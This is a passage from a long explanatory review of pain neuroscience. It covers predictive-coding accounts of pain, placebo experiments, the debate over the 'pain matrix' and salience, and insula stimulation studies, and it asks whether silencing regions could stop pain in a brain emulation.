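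If the input becomes less reliable and its variance rises to 900, *w* rises to 0.9 and the estimate falls to 34. With a variance of 9,900, the estimate is 30.4. As the variance grows without limit, *w* approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the expectation, 30. By the same reasoning, someone with an expectation of 60 would have a pain of 60 with no information from the body. "Expectation" here means a setting in the brain's model of the body, and the person need not be aware of it.

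Whether this explains phantom pain depends on how the brain treats silence from a nerve. If the silence counts as missing information, the expected pain is unchanged. But a silent nerve normally means that nothing is wrong, and in the formula that would be an input of 0 with a small variance, say 10. Combining it with an expectation of 60 with a variance of 100 gives a pain of about 5. The relief after a successful cordotomy fits this second case and the later return of pain fits the first, but nothing in the formula accounts for the change from one to the other.

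### Whether precise expectations weigh more

Many theories allow expectations to change pain. The predictive account differs in the role it gives to precision. A confident expectation should shift pain further towards the expected level than a doubtful one with the same average.

The early evidence came from placebos, treatments with no active ingredient. In a 2001 study discussed by Büchel and colleagues, Pollo and colleagues told some patients that their infusion contained a powerful painkiller and others that it contained either a painkiller or a placebo. The placebo effect, judged by how much pain medication the patients needed, was larger in the first group. But someone with only an even chance of getting a painkiller also expects less relief on average. The instructions changed both the size of the expectation and its precision, so we can't separate their effects using this result.

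A 2010 experiment by Colloca and colleagues comes closer. They first taught people to expect relief by secretly weakening the painful stimulus whenever a treatment was supposedly in use. Four such trials produced a stronger and longer-lasting placebo effect than one, although the researchers weakened the stimulus by the same amount each time. Büchel and colleagues take this to show that repetition made the expectation more precise.

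The most direct test supporting the theory is *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia* (Grahl, Onat and Büchel, 2018). The researchers told 62 healthy men that a device on the arm relieved pain by electrical stimulation, but the device was actually switched off. During training, each man felt heat that he would normally rate at about 70 out of 100 when the device was supposedly off, and about 30 when it was supposedly on. The weaker heat was constant for half the men and varied around the same average for the others. Everyone then received identical heat, of about 50, with and without the supposed treatment.

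The men who had experienced steady relief rated the "treated" heat 6.95 points lower than the untreated heat, compared with only 1.16 points lower for those who had experienced variable relief. This comparison covers only 49 of the men, because Grahl and colleagues excluded those whose ratings during training were not as steady or as variable as intended. They took the cut-offs from a separate group and applied them only to the training data, so they did not select men based on the results being compared. Still, men who give steady ratings may differ in other ways from men who don't.

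Grahl and colleagues also fitted the formula to each of the 62 men. For 31 of them, it fit clearly better than a model in which training had no influence, and for 7 it fit clearly worse. Neither model was clearly better for the remaining 24. Across the whole group, men whose expectations were more precise relative to the input tended to have larger placebo effects, but the correlation was modest (0.31).

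Later tests have mostly gone against this prediction. Derksen, Konttinen and colleagues (2024), in *How the magnitude and precision of pain predictions shape pain experiences*, gave 30 people electric shocks that were always moderately painful. Before each shock, they read either a precise forecast, such as "low pain", or a vague one with about the same midpoint, such as "no pain to moderate pain". Their pain ratings moved towards the forecast, but precise forecasts had no reliably greater effect than vague ones.

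In *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception*, Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues (2025) compared pain with vision in the same 45 people. Before each stimulus, participants saw ten ratings that supposedly came from earlier participants. The researchers had invented these ratings, so they could vary the average and the spread independently. A higher average made painful heat seem more painful and a flickering checkerboard seem higher in contrast. For the checkerboard, the average influenced perception more when the ratings were close together, as the formula predicts. Heat showed a tendency in the same direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

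In *Dynamic expectation strength and precision shape human pain perception* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues found that higher expectations went with more pain, and that this effect was larger when the expectations were less precise, the reverse of the simple prediction. Their 72 participants saw a symbol that correctly forecast a strong or a weak laser pulse three times out of four. The researchers calculated each person's changing expectation from the pain of earlier pulses, with recent ones counting most, and treated it as more precise when it had recently varied less.

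These studies define precision differently. Grahl and colleagues based it on how steadily a treatment had worked, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues on the spread of other people's supposed ratings, and Li and colleagues on the stability of a calculated expectation. People might well trust their own steady relief more than strangers' ratings. In *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia*, Camerone, Tosi and Romano (2025) report that people's confidence in an expectation did help to predict their pain. Uncertainty about a coming pain can also be unpleasant in itself, which might raise the pain and hide the effect of precision. But a meta-analysis of 70 studies, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite, found that unpredictable pain was on average no worse than predictable pain. Expectations clearly shift pain ratings, but it is much less certain that they do so in proportion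 to their precision.

### Expectation and surprise in the brain

If the brain compares predictions with input, some neurons should carry the prediction and others the error. In *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain*, Geuter, Boll and colleagues (2017) looked for both signals with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Twenty-eight people saw one of three symbols, which meant a 25, 50 or 75% chance of painful heat, and then felt either painful heat or warmth.

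A region that registered only the strength of the heat would respond the same way whichever symbol appeared. If a region combined prediction and error, its response to warmth would grow as pain became more likely, because the prediction was higher, while its response to painful heat could shrink, because the pain was less surprising. The anterior insula showed this second pattern, most clearly on the right, and the error contributed about twice as much to its signal as the prediction did. The posterior insula's response followed the strength of the heat.

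This doesn't show that expected pain hurt less. Participants only had to classify each stimulus as painful or not, and they did so correctly 94% of the time. Their pupil and sweat responses also followed the pattern of prediction and error. The anterior insula might therefore have been responding to surprise, or to the arousal that goes with it, regardless of how much pain the participants felt.

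Horing and Büchel (2022), in *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals*, separated pain from surprise in general by teaching 47 people to predict both painful heat and loud sounds. According to *The Role of the Insula in Chronic Pain and Associated Structural Changes*, the anterior insula responded to the size of the prediction error for both heat and sound, whether the stimulus was stronger or weaker than expected. The upper part of the posterior insula distinguished stimuli that were stronger than expected from those that were weaker, but only for pain.

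Two studies from 2018 suggest that the front of the insula also contains information specific to pain. *Sensory-specific predictive models in the human anterior insula* reports that in both studies, expecting pain changed how the middle and front of the insula responded to a painful stimulus, while expecting something equally unpleasant but painless did not. A scan averages over many cells, so the same area may well contain both neurons that encode particular predictions and neurons that respond to surprise of any kind.

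Other regions respond to prediction errors too. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* describes experiments in which pain worse than expected activated parts of the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex, and pain milder than expected activated the amygdala and part of the midbrain. Grahl and colleagues found that activity in the periaqueductal grey, which helps control the signals entering through the spinal cord, varied with the relative precision of the expectation.

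Büchel and colleagues therefore argue that expectations act throughout a single system, from the cortex to the spinal cord. If they are right, no single place in the brain turns nociception into pain. Removing a source of predictions could even make pain worse. Placebo relief disappears when researchers disrupt the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, and some people with Alzheimer's disease also lose it. In the worked example, removing the reassuring expectation of 30 would leave the patient with the full 70.

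### Changed pain or changed ratings

Almost all of these experiments rely on ratings, and someone who has just seen the number 70 may give a higher number without feeling more pain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that people whose pain ratings followed the cues closely also tended to follow them when rating the checkerboards (the correlation was 0.82), which fits this explanation. The cues didn't measurably change activity in the sensory part of the thalamus or the upper posterior insula, or in a brain-wide pattern that tracks pain from injury. Derksen and colleagues measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden noise, a reflex that is hard to control deliberately, and found no significant effect of the forecasts on it.

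The evidence from placebos is harder to explain in this way. Drugs that block the body's own opioids can at least partly abolish placebo pain relief, and there is no obvious reason why they would change how people use a rating scale. Büchel and colleagues report that functional MRI has also shown weaker spinal cord responses to painful heat during placebo treatment. Some expectations therefore seem to reduce the injury signal before it reaches the brain.

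A treatment that has apparently worked several times may have a stronger effect than a set of invented ratings. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues deliberately used cues unrelated to the strength of the heat, so participants never had an experience that confirmed them. Their null results for the early stages of pain processing may therefore not apply to expectations learned from experience. The results also do not prove that the cues changed only how participants rated their pain, because a change at a later stage in the brain could still be a change in what the person feels.

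### Room for almost any result

If researchers don't measure precision independently, they can use it to explain any outcome, concluding that the expectation was precise after a large placebo effect and vague after a small one. They can also add parts to the theory when the formula fails. With fixed variances, the formula makes the shift in pain proportional to the error, so a forecast that is wrong by 8 points should have twice the effect of one that is wrong by 4. Derksen and colleagues found no such steady increase in another experiment with 30 people. For very painful shocks, the standardised effect was 0.93 when the forecast was 4 points too low, 1.24 at 6 points and 0.82 at 8 points.

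Büchel and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They suggest that when severe pain follows a supposed treatment, people may stop believing they are being treated and instead believe, for instance, that someone is deceiving them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone can predict when people will change their belief. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues looked for a weaker effect at large errors and didn't find one.

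Recordings of brain rhythms pose a similar problem. *The temporal and spectral characteristics of expectations and prediction errors* (Strube, Rose and colleagues, 2021) reports that larger prediction errors about heat went with less activity in the fast gamma band, measured with scalp electrodes. In vision and hearing, larger errors go with more gamma activity. If either an increase or a decrease can count as a sign of prediction error, finding one is weak support for predictive accounts.

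A defender can reply that predictive coding is a framework, and that particular models within it make predictions that could prove false. For example, Grahl and colleagues estimated both variances from separate ratings before comparing the formula's prediction with the treated ratings. The reply seems right, but tests since 2024 give little support to the simplest model, in which pain is only a precision-weighted average.

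### Why the expectation isn't corrected

Prediction errors are supposed to correct expectations as well as change perceptions. Suppose someone's injury has healed and the input is now 10, but the expectation is still 60. With *w* at 0.75, the first estimate is 47.5. If that becomes the next expectation, the following estimate is about 38, then 31, and after ten rounds it is below 13. On these assumptions chronic pain should fade quickly, but it often doesn't. Büchel and colleagues restrict their account to brief pain in healthy people.

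One explanation for persistent pain is that the input to the brain has not returned to normal. In central sensitisation, neurons in the dorsal horn amplify the signals they receive, so the brain may get strong input from tissue that has healed. The brain's expectation of strong input would then be accurate and need no correcting. *Investigating the Influence of Experimentally Induced Secondary Hyperalgesia on Pain Prediction Error* describes a planned virtual reality experiment to test whether such amplification disturbs how people revise their predictions.

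Alternatively, the expectation may be so precise that errors barely change it. In the example, raising *w* to 0.99 would keep the estimate above 55 after ten rounds. This describes an expectation that resists change but doesn't explain how it came to be that way. An expectation can also persist because it raises the pain people feel. If they learn by comparing what they expected with what they felt, the error then looks smaller than it is. In the study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, the useless cues still affected ratings in the last part of the session, though less than at the start. But the study covered a single session, and chronic pain can last for decades.

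The theory can more easily explain why pain persists after the loss of input. If the brain treats the absence of input as missing information, no error corrects its expectation of pain, so the pain can continue indefinitely. The theory still has to explain why the brain expects pain in the first place, since most people with a numbed arm feel an arm that doesn't hurt. If it can explain that, blocking every injury signal in an emulation might preserve an existing pain by removing the only evidence against it.

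## Whether the brain's responses to painful stimuli are specific to pain

If blocking signals from the body can leave pain in place, an alternative is to silence the brain regions that respond when something hurts. Scanning studies have found a consistent set of these regions, called the pain matrix. But most of them also respond to a sudden noise, so their activity may have less to do with pain than the name suggests.

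### From the neuromatrix to the pain matrix

From the early 1990s, researchers burned, pricked or shocked volunteers in brain scanners and found increased activity in the thalamus, S1, S2, the insula and the ACC. The activity usually increased with the pain volunteers reported, and distracting them could reduce both. Many researchers concluded that these regions produce pain.

Researchers took the name "pain matrix" from Melzack's neuromatrix. Mouraux and colleagues (2011) point out in *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"* that adding the word "pain" changed the idea, because pain is only one of the outputs of Melzack's network. Some later researchers kept the idea that experience emerges from the network as a whole, but treated pain as its only relevant output. Others treated the matrix as a list of regions with separate functions, as in the traditional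 division between a lateral system for sensation and a medial one for unpleasantness. If the regions did have separate functions, it might be possible to remove the unpleasantness of pain and keep the rest.

The interpretation also matters outside the laboratory. Lawyers have used scans as evidence of pain, and researchers have used them to infer pain in minimally conscious patients, who show only slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Mouraux and Iannetti quote a 2015 press release about a study of newborns, which concluded that babies feel pain as adults do because their brains "light up in a very similar way".

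### Why a reliable response can be weak evidence

The press release relied on reverse inference, which means inferring a person's mental state from their brain activity. Most pain experiments measure how often a response occurs when someone is in pain. Detecting pain with a scan requires knowing how often someone is in pain when the response occurs, and these two frequencies can be very different.

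Suppose we observe a person at 1,000 moments, and the person is in pain at 100 of them. A certain brain response occurs at 95 of the painful moments. It also occurs at 30% of the 900 painless moments, or 270 times, because of noises, flashes and taps on the shoulder. The probability of pain given the response is then:

P(pain | response) = 95 ÷ (95 + 270) ≈ 26%

If the response occurred at only 1% of the painless moments, the probability of pain given the response would be 95 ÷ (95 + 9), or about 91%. The response accompanies pain equally often in both cases, so studying only painful moments would not distinguish them.

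The answer also depends on how common pain is. In an experiment where half the stimuli hurt, the response with the 30% false alarm rate would indicate pain correctly 76% of the time. It could be far less informative in an unresponsive patient or an emulation if pain were rarer there.

Researchers have disputed whether the upper part of the ACC is selective for pain, meaning that it responds more to pain than to other things. (A specific response would occur only with pain, which nobody can prove because it would require testing every painless condition.) In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger claimed that this area is selective. They used Neurosynth, a tool that relates the brain activity reported in published studies to the words in those studies, and found that activity in the area was associated more reliably with words for pain than with words for attention or mental conflict.

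Yarkoni, in *Still not selective*, objected that the statistic they used measures how confident we can be that an association exists, and doesn't show that the region prefers pain. Other researchers sorted the studies in the same database by topic, and Mouraux and Iannetti report that a study showing activity in this area had a 12% chance of being about pain, compared with 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. These figures partly reflect how many studies of each topic the database contains, but they give little reason to infer pain from activity there.

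### Pain, touch, sound and light in the same scanner

To test how selective the pain matrix is, researchers have to compare painful stimuli with painless ones that people notice just as readily. Mouraux and colleagues scanned 14 healthy volunteers while giving them painful pricks, harmless touches, sounds and flashes in random order. The volunteers rated the stimuli for salience, which is how much something stands out and draws attention, whatever sense it arrives through. The average rating was 6.1 for the painful stimuli and between 5.0 and 5.2 for the other three.

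All four kinds of stimuli produced extremely similar responses in the thalamus, S2, the insula and the ACC, and these shared responses were larger for stimuli that people rated as more salient. Painful stimuli and harmless touch both also activated S1 and a small additional part of S2. The researchers found no response that was unique to pain.

However, the volunteers knew that the next stimulus might hurt, so the sounds and flashes could have activated the pain matrix by making them tense. Mouraux and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which 14 people heard only sounds. Rare new sounds, and sounds that the participants had to listen for, produced responses in much the same brain areas.

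Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderately stronger brain response to pain. The salience ratings didn't differ by a statistically significant amount, but that doesn't show that the stimuli were equally salient. In *A Multisensory fMRI Investigation of Nociceptive-Preferential Cortical Regions and Responses* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 people, using laser pulses, mild electrical pulses, tones and images of a white disc. The average intensity ratings for all four were between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 10.

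The responses again overlapped widely, but parts of the insula, the cingulate cortex, the neighbouring operculum and an area involved in planning movement responded more strongly to the laser than to any other stimulus. Other areas, including further parts of the cingulate cortex, showed a statistically significant response only to the laser, though they may have responded to the other stimuli too weakly to reach the statistical threshold. A painful pulse may also draw more attention than a tone of the same rated intensity, so these regions may respond most strongly to pain itself or to whatever is hardest to ignore.

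### When the response and the pain come apart

Another way to separate pain from salience is to change one while keeping the other constant. *The Pain Matrix Reloaded* (Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues, 2011) reviews experiments that did this, many of them using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

In one of these experiments, people received three identical laser pulses, one second apart. The second and third pulses hurt as much as the first, but the brain's response to them was significantly smaller. The response shrank because people could tell when the next pulse was coming, not because the neurons needed time to recover. In experiments where the interval varied unpredictably, repeated pulses produced full-sized responses even when they were only a quarter of a second apart.

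In another experiment, participants had to respond to visual signals while laser pulses landed on one part of the left hand. In 17% of the trials, a pulse of the same intensity landed on a different part of the hand. These pulses produced larger brain responses, and people reacted more slowly to the visual signal, presumably because the unexpected pulse had distracted them. Going without sleep made the brain's responses to painful stimuli smaller, even though people tended to find the stimuli more painful.

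Parts of the pain matrix can respond when someone is asleep or unconscious. Sleeping volunteers received stimuli that they had called painful when awake. About 70% of the stimuli caused no sign of arousal but still produced brain responses, though smaller ones. The anaesthetic propofol, at a dose that made people unconscious, suppressed the response in the ACC but not in S2 or the insula.

Legrain and colleagues conclude that the responses mostly come from a system that detects important events, especially threats to the body, and directs attention to them. This would also explain why the responses usually grow with pain, since a more painful burn is also more salient. In one experiment they describe, rare strong pulses among weak ones produced enlarged responses, but rare weak pulses among strong ones did not. They attribute this to salience, since a strong pulse stands out more. A defender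 of the pain matrix could reply that the strong pulses also hurt more.

Most of these experiments concern the brief reaction to a sudden stimulus, but chronic pain can continue for hours without any particular event to notice. *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia* reports that, in people with a condition that causes attacks of pain, pain during attacks without any outside stimulus was linked to activity in areas involved in valuation and learning. The standard pain matrix may therefore reflect how the brain reacts when pain begins more than how it sustains pain.

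### People who have never felt pain

Supporters of the pain matrix also objected to the experiments with sounds and flashes on the grounds that the supposedly painless stimuli might have involved some pain. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tried to rule this out by scanning two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. Mutations in the gene SCN9A had disabled a sodium channel, Nav1.7, in their peripheral nerves, which prevented them from feeling pain but left their sense of touch intact.

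These two people and four controls of similar age received 24 one-second pricks on the back of the right hand from a tip 0.2 millimetres wide, pressed with a force of about 47 grams. Both groups felt the pricks about equally strongly, with average ratings of 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, whereas the two people with the mutations felt no pain. Yet both of them showed normal activity in the pain matrix. Salomons and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the matrix as a whole, or in the thalamus, ACC, S2 or insula separately.

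A comparison of two people with four could detect only a very large difference, so it can't establish that the two groups' responses were equally strong. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison, because if even one person shows the response without feeling pain, the response isn't sufficient for pain.

In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Tor Wager objected that the researchers had not isolated the pain-related part of the controls' brain activity. Wager would have made the stimulus stronger and compared how the activity changed in each group. The objection is reasonable because the controls' responses may have combined a large reaction to being touched with a smaller one to being hurt, and people who feel no pain would lack only the smaller one. Mouraux told the magazine that more caution would be needed if the study were the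 only evidence, but that the evidence as a whole was becoming convincing.

The mutations act on nerves outside the brain, so the two people might have an intact pain circuit that has never received the signals that would activate it. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether such a circuit exists, but it shows that looking for the usual scan response is a poor way to find one.

### What the scans could be missing

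A scan divides the brain into small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons. Zhang, Li and colleagues analysed blocks 3 millimetres across and blurred the images over 8 millimetres, a routine step that reduces noise. If a few pain-selective neurons were scattered among many that respond to anything sudden, the scans could show almost the same response to a burn as to a loud bang.

Recordings from single neurons can avoid this problem, and Mouraux and Iannetti review several. In one study, researchers found 123 neurons near S2 in monkeys that responded to stimulation of the body, but only five responded exclusively to painful stimuli. In a later study, 21 of 244 neurons responded to painful heat. About a third of these 21 also responded when the monkey saw a new or threatening object approach the part of the body the neuron served. Researchers who tested only heat and touch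 might have called them pain neurons.

Recordings from the human ACC gave a similar result. In four patients, eleven neurons responded to painful heat or pricks but not to harmless touch. Three of these neurons also responded when the patient expected or watched a painful stimulus. Neurons that respond only to pain therefore seem to be rare, although researchers may not have looked in the right places.

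Pain might not need neurons that respond only to pain. The eye has only three kinds of colour receptor, and we see orange because of the relative activity of all three. In the same way, one pattern of activity in the insula and ACC might produce pain while another pattern in the same neurons accompanies a loud noise. Wager takes a similar view, and believes the network for pain lies largely within the pain matrix even though the overall level of activity there doesn't reveal it. To be specific to pain, such a pattern would have to be absent when people notice something equally salient but painless, which is the same test a region has to pass.

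Another reply is that salience is part of pain. Pain evolved to capture attention, and Legrain and colleagues agree that attention strongly affects how painful a stimulus feels. If we subtract everything a burn has in common with a fire alarm, we may subtract part of the pain too. But what is left must include whatever makes the burn painful, since the alarm doesn't hurt. Mouraux and Iannetti give the example of fingernails scraping a blackboard, which is unpleasant and very hard to ignore but not painful.

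### Differences between people

Regions that respond equally strongly to pain and sound can still carry different information about them. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging-Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information by comparing people with one another. They combined six datasets totaling 1,046 participants. To compare pain with other senses, they used the 399 participants who had received painful laser pulses, harmless electrical pulses, tones and flashes. As in the earlier studies, the four kinds of stimuli activated largely overlapping areas.

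The participants' average pain ratings for ten identical laser pulses ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. People who gave higher ratings tended to have larger responses in S1, S2, the ACC, the insula, the thalamus and the cerebellum, which is best known for its role in movement. The strongest correlations were around 0.4, so the response in any one region accounted for at most about 16% of the variance in ratings between people.

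For sounds and flashes, the size of the brain's response correlated with people's ratings only in small, scattered areas. The correlations for pain were significantly stronger across much of the pain matrix. The correlations for touch differed significantly from those for pain only in some small areas, notably in S1 and two regions involved in movement. The evidence for a response specific to pain is therefore much weaker when pain is compared with touch, which is also felt through the skin.

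Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not measure salience. People who find a laser pulse more painful probably also find it harder to ignore, so salience could explain some of the correlations. *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* (2025) partly addresses this problem by matching painful and painless stimuli for rated intensity, which is usually closely related to salience. After matching, the variability of people's brain responses was still more strongly related to how well they could tell intensities apart for painful stimuli than for painless ones. But the study had no direct ratings of salience either, and a painful stimulus may draw more attention than an equally intense painless one. A study that Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence, finding that part of the parietal operculum responded to painful stimuli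 but not to equally salient sounds.

The number of participants may explain why earlier studies disagreed. One study of 101 people found no single region whose response was related to pain sensitivity. Zhang, Lu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 280 people to detect even half of the correlations they found.

Those correlations don't identify a good target for silencing. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict pain sensitivity from activity across the whole brain, and it explained about 24% of the differences between people. When they removed one region at a time and refitted the model, its performance never fell by more than 2 percentage points. This shows that information about someone's pain sensitivity is available in many parts of the brain, but not what would happen if a region were removed from the brain itself.

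### Two routes from the thalamus

Somervail, Perovic and colleagues (2025), in *A two-system theory of sensory-evoked brain responses*, offer an explanation for why a burn and a loud noise produce such similar responses. They argue that sensory signals leave the thalamus by two parallel systems. The lemniscal system carries detailed information about one sense to the matching area of cortex, such as S1 for touch. The extralemniscal system starts in the intralaminar and midline nuclei, in the inner part of the thalamus. It receives signals from several senses and sends fibres to much of the cortex. It responds strongly to sudden changes but carries little information about what has changed.

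The extralemniscal system produces a large EEG wave called the vertex potential, which is strongest at the top of the head. According to the theory, this wave dominates the response to the brief, isolated stimuli that most laboratories use, including the laser pulses in pain research. It shrinks when stimuli arrive at regular intervals of less than about two seconds, which fits the experiment with three laser pulses. The lemniscal system can keep responding reliably to ten stimuli a second.

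The best evidence that these are separate systems comes from animals. Removing the auditory cortex abolished the early, local response to a sound but left the vertex potential intact, while barbiturate anaesthesia did the opposite. In cats and monkeys, an electrical pulse in the intralaminar nuclei produced a large response across the cortex, but the same pulse a few millimetres further out produced only a small response confined to S1.

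Much of this evidence comes from experiments with sounds and harmless touch, and Somervail and colleagues are unsure which cells in the thalamus produce the widespread response. But the theory explains why brain responses to painful and painless stimuli look so alike in a scanner. On this theory, a strong widespread response to a pinch would also be poor evidence that an animal or an emulation had felt it, because the anaesthetic chloralose makes extralemniscal responses larger while abolishing consciousness.

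The results of thalamotomy are harder to reconcile with the theory. The central lateral nucleus, which some surgeons now destroy to treat chronic pain, is one of the intralaminar nuclei. If these nuclei only alerted the cortex to sudden changes, it's not clear why destroying one would relieve steady pain. Alerting may help to sustain pain, or the nuclei may have other functions too. Somervail and colleagues note that neighbouring cells there can have quite different connections, which makes the second explanation plausible. The evidence that thalamotomy relieves pain is also thin, so there may be less to explain.

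### Silencing whatever responds

Suppose researchers pinched an emulation's simulated hand and switched off the regions that responded most strongly. They might disable much of the system that directs attention to sudden events, and the emulation would stop reacting to a pinch and perhaps also to a shout or a flash of light. If its pain depended on neurons elsewhere, the pain could continue, and the researchers would have removed some of the reactions that might have revealed it. This is a realistic worry, because *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who still felt pain, at times excessively, after extensive damage to the insula, ACC and amygdala on both sides of the brain.

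Silencing the brain regions that respond to painful stimuli could stop an emulation's pain even if their neurons respond to every sudden event, because those neurons may still be necessary for pain. In that case, silencing them would also remove much of the emulation's alertness.

Researchers could narrow down which neurons to switch off by comparing the brain's responses to painful stimuli with its responses to painless ones that are equally sudden, unpleasant and hard to ignore. In an emulation, they could record every neuron during this comparison, which no scanner can do, and switch off only those whose activity differed. Some of these neurons would probably respond to the pain without contributing to it, and researchers could identify the ones that do contribute only by switching them off.

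## The posterior insula and parietal operculum

The operculo-insular cortex, deep in the fold at the side of the brain, is the best candidate for a pain centre in the cortex, if there is one. It receives most of the spinothalamic input to the cortex in monkeys, and it is the only part of the human cortex where electrical stimulation regularly causes pain. A stroke there can dull the feeling of a burn. But some people develop lasting pain after such a stroke, which suggests that removing the area might not stop pain.

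### Searching the cortex with electrodes

For more than 20 years, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the surface of the cortex in patients who were awake during epilepsy surgery and asked them what they felt. As *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* recounts, Penfield's group in Montreal mapped touch and movement in detail but found no pain centre. When S1 was stimulated, patients felt tingling or a change in temperature, but not pain. The idea that the cortex has no pain area persisted for years.

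Penfield got responses from 82 points on the insula in 36 patients. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, 32 of the responses were effects such as nausea, a strange taste or chewing, and 30 were movements or feelings of tingling, numbness or warmth. But Penfield could reach the insula only after cutting away part of the operculum, and the back of the insula remained largely inaccessible.

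Neurologists can now stimulate this area through thin electrodes that surgeons insert deep into the brain to find where a patient's seizures begin. In 2012 Mazzola and colleagues analysed 4,160 stimulations in 164 such patients, with electrodes in every lobe. Only 60 (1.4%) caused pain, all at sites in the inner operculum or the posterior insula. The voltage needed to cause pain was lowest at the very back of the insula and increased towards the front. Stimulating S1, the outer part of S2 or the cingulate cortex caused no pain, although all three belong to the pain matrix.

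Even in the operculo-insular cortex, only about 10% of responses to stimulation were painful. In the insula, 35% of responses were painless feelings such as tingling and numbness. Other researchers have found pain somewhat more often, or in a slightly different place. *"First pain" in humans* cites a series of 14 patients who felt burning, stinging or disabling pain at 17 of 93 sites in the insula. In a 2010 series of 25 patients, Afif and colleagues recorded eight painful responses, including headache and throat pain, all from a fold in the front half of the insula. The area where stimulation causes pain may therefore have less definite borders than Mazzola and colleagues' results suggest.

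### Pain, warmth and touch at neighbouring sites

These patients all had epilepsy, and Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016) object in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* that stimulating the insula seems to cause vivid pain mainly when the tissue is epileptic. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), at Stanford, largely answer this objection in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*. They stimulated 342 pairs of neighbouring electrode contacts in the insulae of 50 patients, excluding contacts in epileptic tissue. The patients didn't know when the current was on, and the researchers counted a sensation only if it returned when they repeated the stimulation, grew with the current and never occurred in sham trials.

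Stimulation caused pain, heat or both at 56 of the 342 contact pairs, in 15 patients. Some of these pairs produced only heat, so fewer than 56 caused pain. The dorsal posterior region, at the upper back of the insula, produced 78.5% of the pain and temperature responses, and the region just below it produced the rest. Thirty-seven patients had contacts in the posterior insula, so at least 22 of them felt neither pain nor heat. Their contacts may have missed the area that produces these sensations, since doctors had placed them to find seizures.

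The dorsal posterior region contains a map of the body, with the leg at the back, the arm in front of it and the mouth further forward. Of the sites there that produced pain, temperature or touch sensations, 64% produced them in a single part of the body, most often the arm and especially the hand. When patients could say which side the sensation was on, it was almost always the side opposite the electrode. Recordings from another 37 patients, in Italy, showed the same order, with electrical pulses to nerves in the leg, arm and face producing early responses progressively further forward.

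This map might allow surgeons to treat pain in one part of the body, and Parvizi and colleagues suggest facial pain as an example. But the map also covers other sensations. Some sites produced pain without heat, and none produced cold. Others in the same region produced warmth, with or without pain, or only tingling, numbness or pressure. Destroying the region would therefore probably affect warmth and touch as well as pain.

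An emulation would allow finer choices if different neurons produce the different sensations. The stimulation results can't show whether they do, because each contact was over two millimetres long and the current must have affected a great many cells at once.

### The influence of the front of the insula

Stimulation through 81 of 93 electrodes in the very front of the insula produced no sensation, even though the current was as strong as at other sites. Yet this area became active when patients doing a computer task saw a rare image that required a different response from the usual one. It seems to help detect important events, as the salience explanation of the pain matrix predicts.

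Parvizi and colleagues also tested how strongly different parts of the insula affect one another. They delivered about 40 single pulses, two seconds apart, to one site and recorded the responses at others. A strong, early response that was consistent from pulse to pulse suggested a direct connection. On their scale, the front's influence on the dorsal posterior region averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 in the opposite direction. The front's influence on the region below that averaged 0.45, compared with 0.27 in the opposite direction. The front also had strong connections with the ACC and other parts of the prefrontal cortex, while the dorsal posterior region was mainly connected to S2.

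The researchers propose that thoughts and expectations could change pain by this route, which would fit predictive accounts of pain. But the experiment measured how artificial pulses spread, and nobody stimulated the front of the insula during pain to see whether the pain changed. The imbalance was also smallest for the dorsal posterior region, which is most closely linked to pain.

### Blood flow during long-lasting pain

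Most scanning studies use brief stimuli, which startle people as well as hurting them. Segerdahl, Mezue and colleagues (2015), in *The dorsal posterior insula subserves a fundamental role in human pain*, looked instead for brain areas whose activity follows slowly changing pain. They caused pain in 17 volunteers with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and relieved it with a cooling water bottle. The experiment lasted nearly two hours, and the volunteers rated their pain every two and a half minutes. The dorsal posterior insula on the side opposite the pain was the only area where blood flow rose and fell with the ratings.

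Technology Networks' *'Ouch zone' in the brain identified* reported that the team planned to try switching the area off in patients with intractable pain. Davis, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) warned in *Evidence against pain specificity in the dorsal posterior insula* that talk of a pain centre could encourage surgeons to treat pain by making lesions, an approach they described as largely ineffective.

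They also criticised the experiment. Segerdahl and colleagues had used a vibrating stimulus to check that the response was specific to pain, but only for a short time and in fewer people, and they had not directly compared the responses to vibration and pain. One brain atlas gave a 63% probability that the peak response was in the operculum and a 31% probability that it was in the insula.

In their reply, *The dorsal posterior insula is not an island in pain* (2015), Segerdahl and colleagues pointed out that the vibration test had 12 participants, not the seven their critics had stated. They cited a different atlas that placed the response in the insula. They also made the missing comparison between pain and vibration, with 12 people in each condition and average ratings of about 3 out of 10 for both. The dorsal posterior insula followed the intensity of pain more closely than that of vibration.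 This answers the main statistical objection, though the groups were small.

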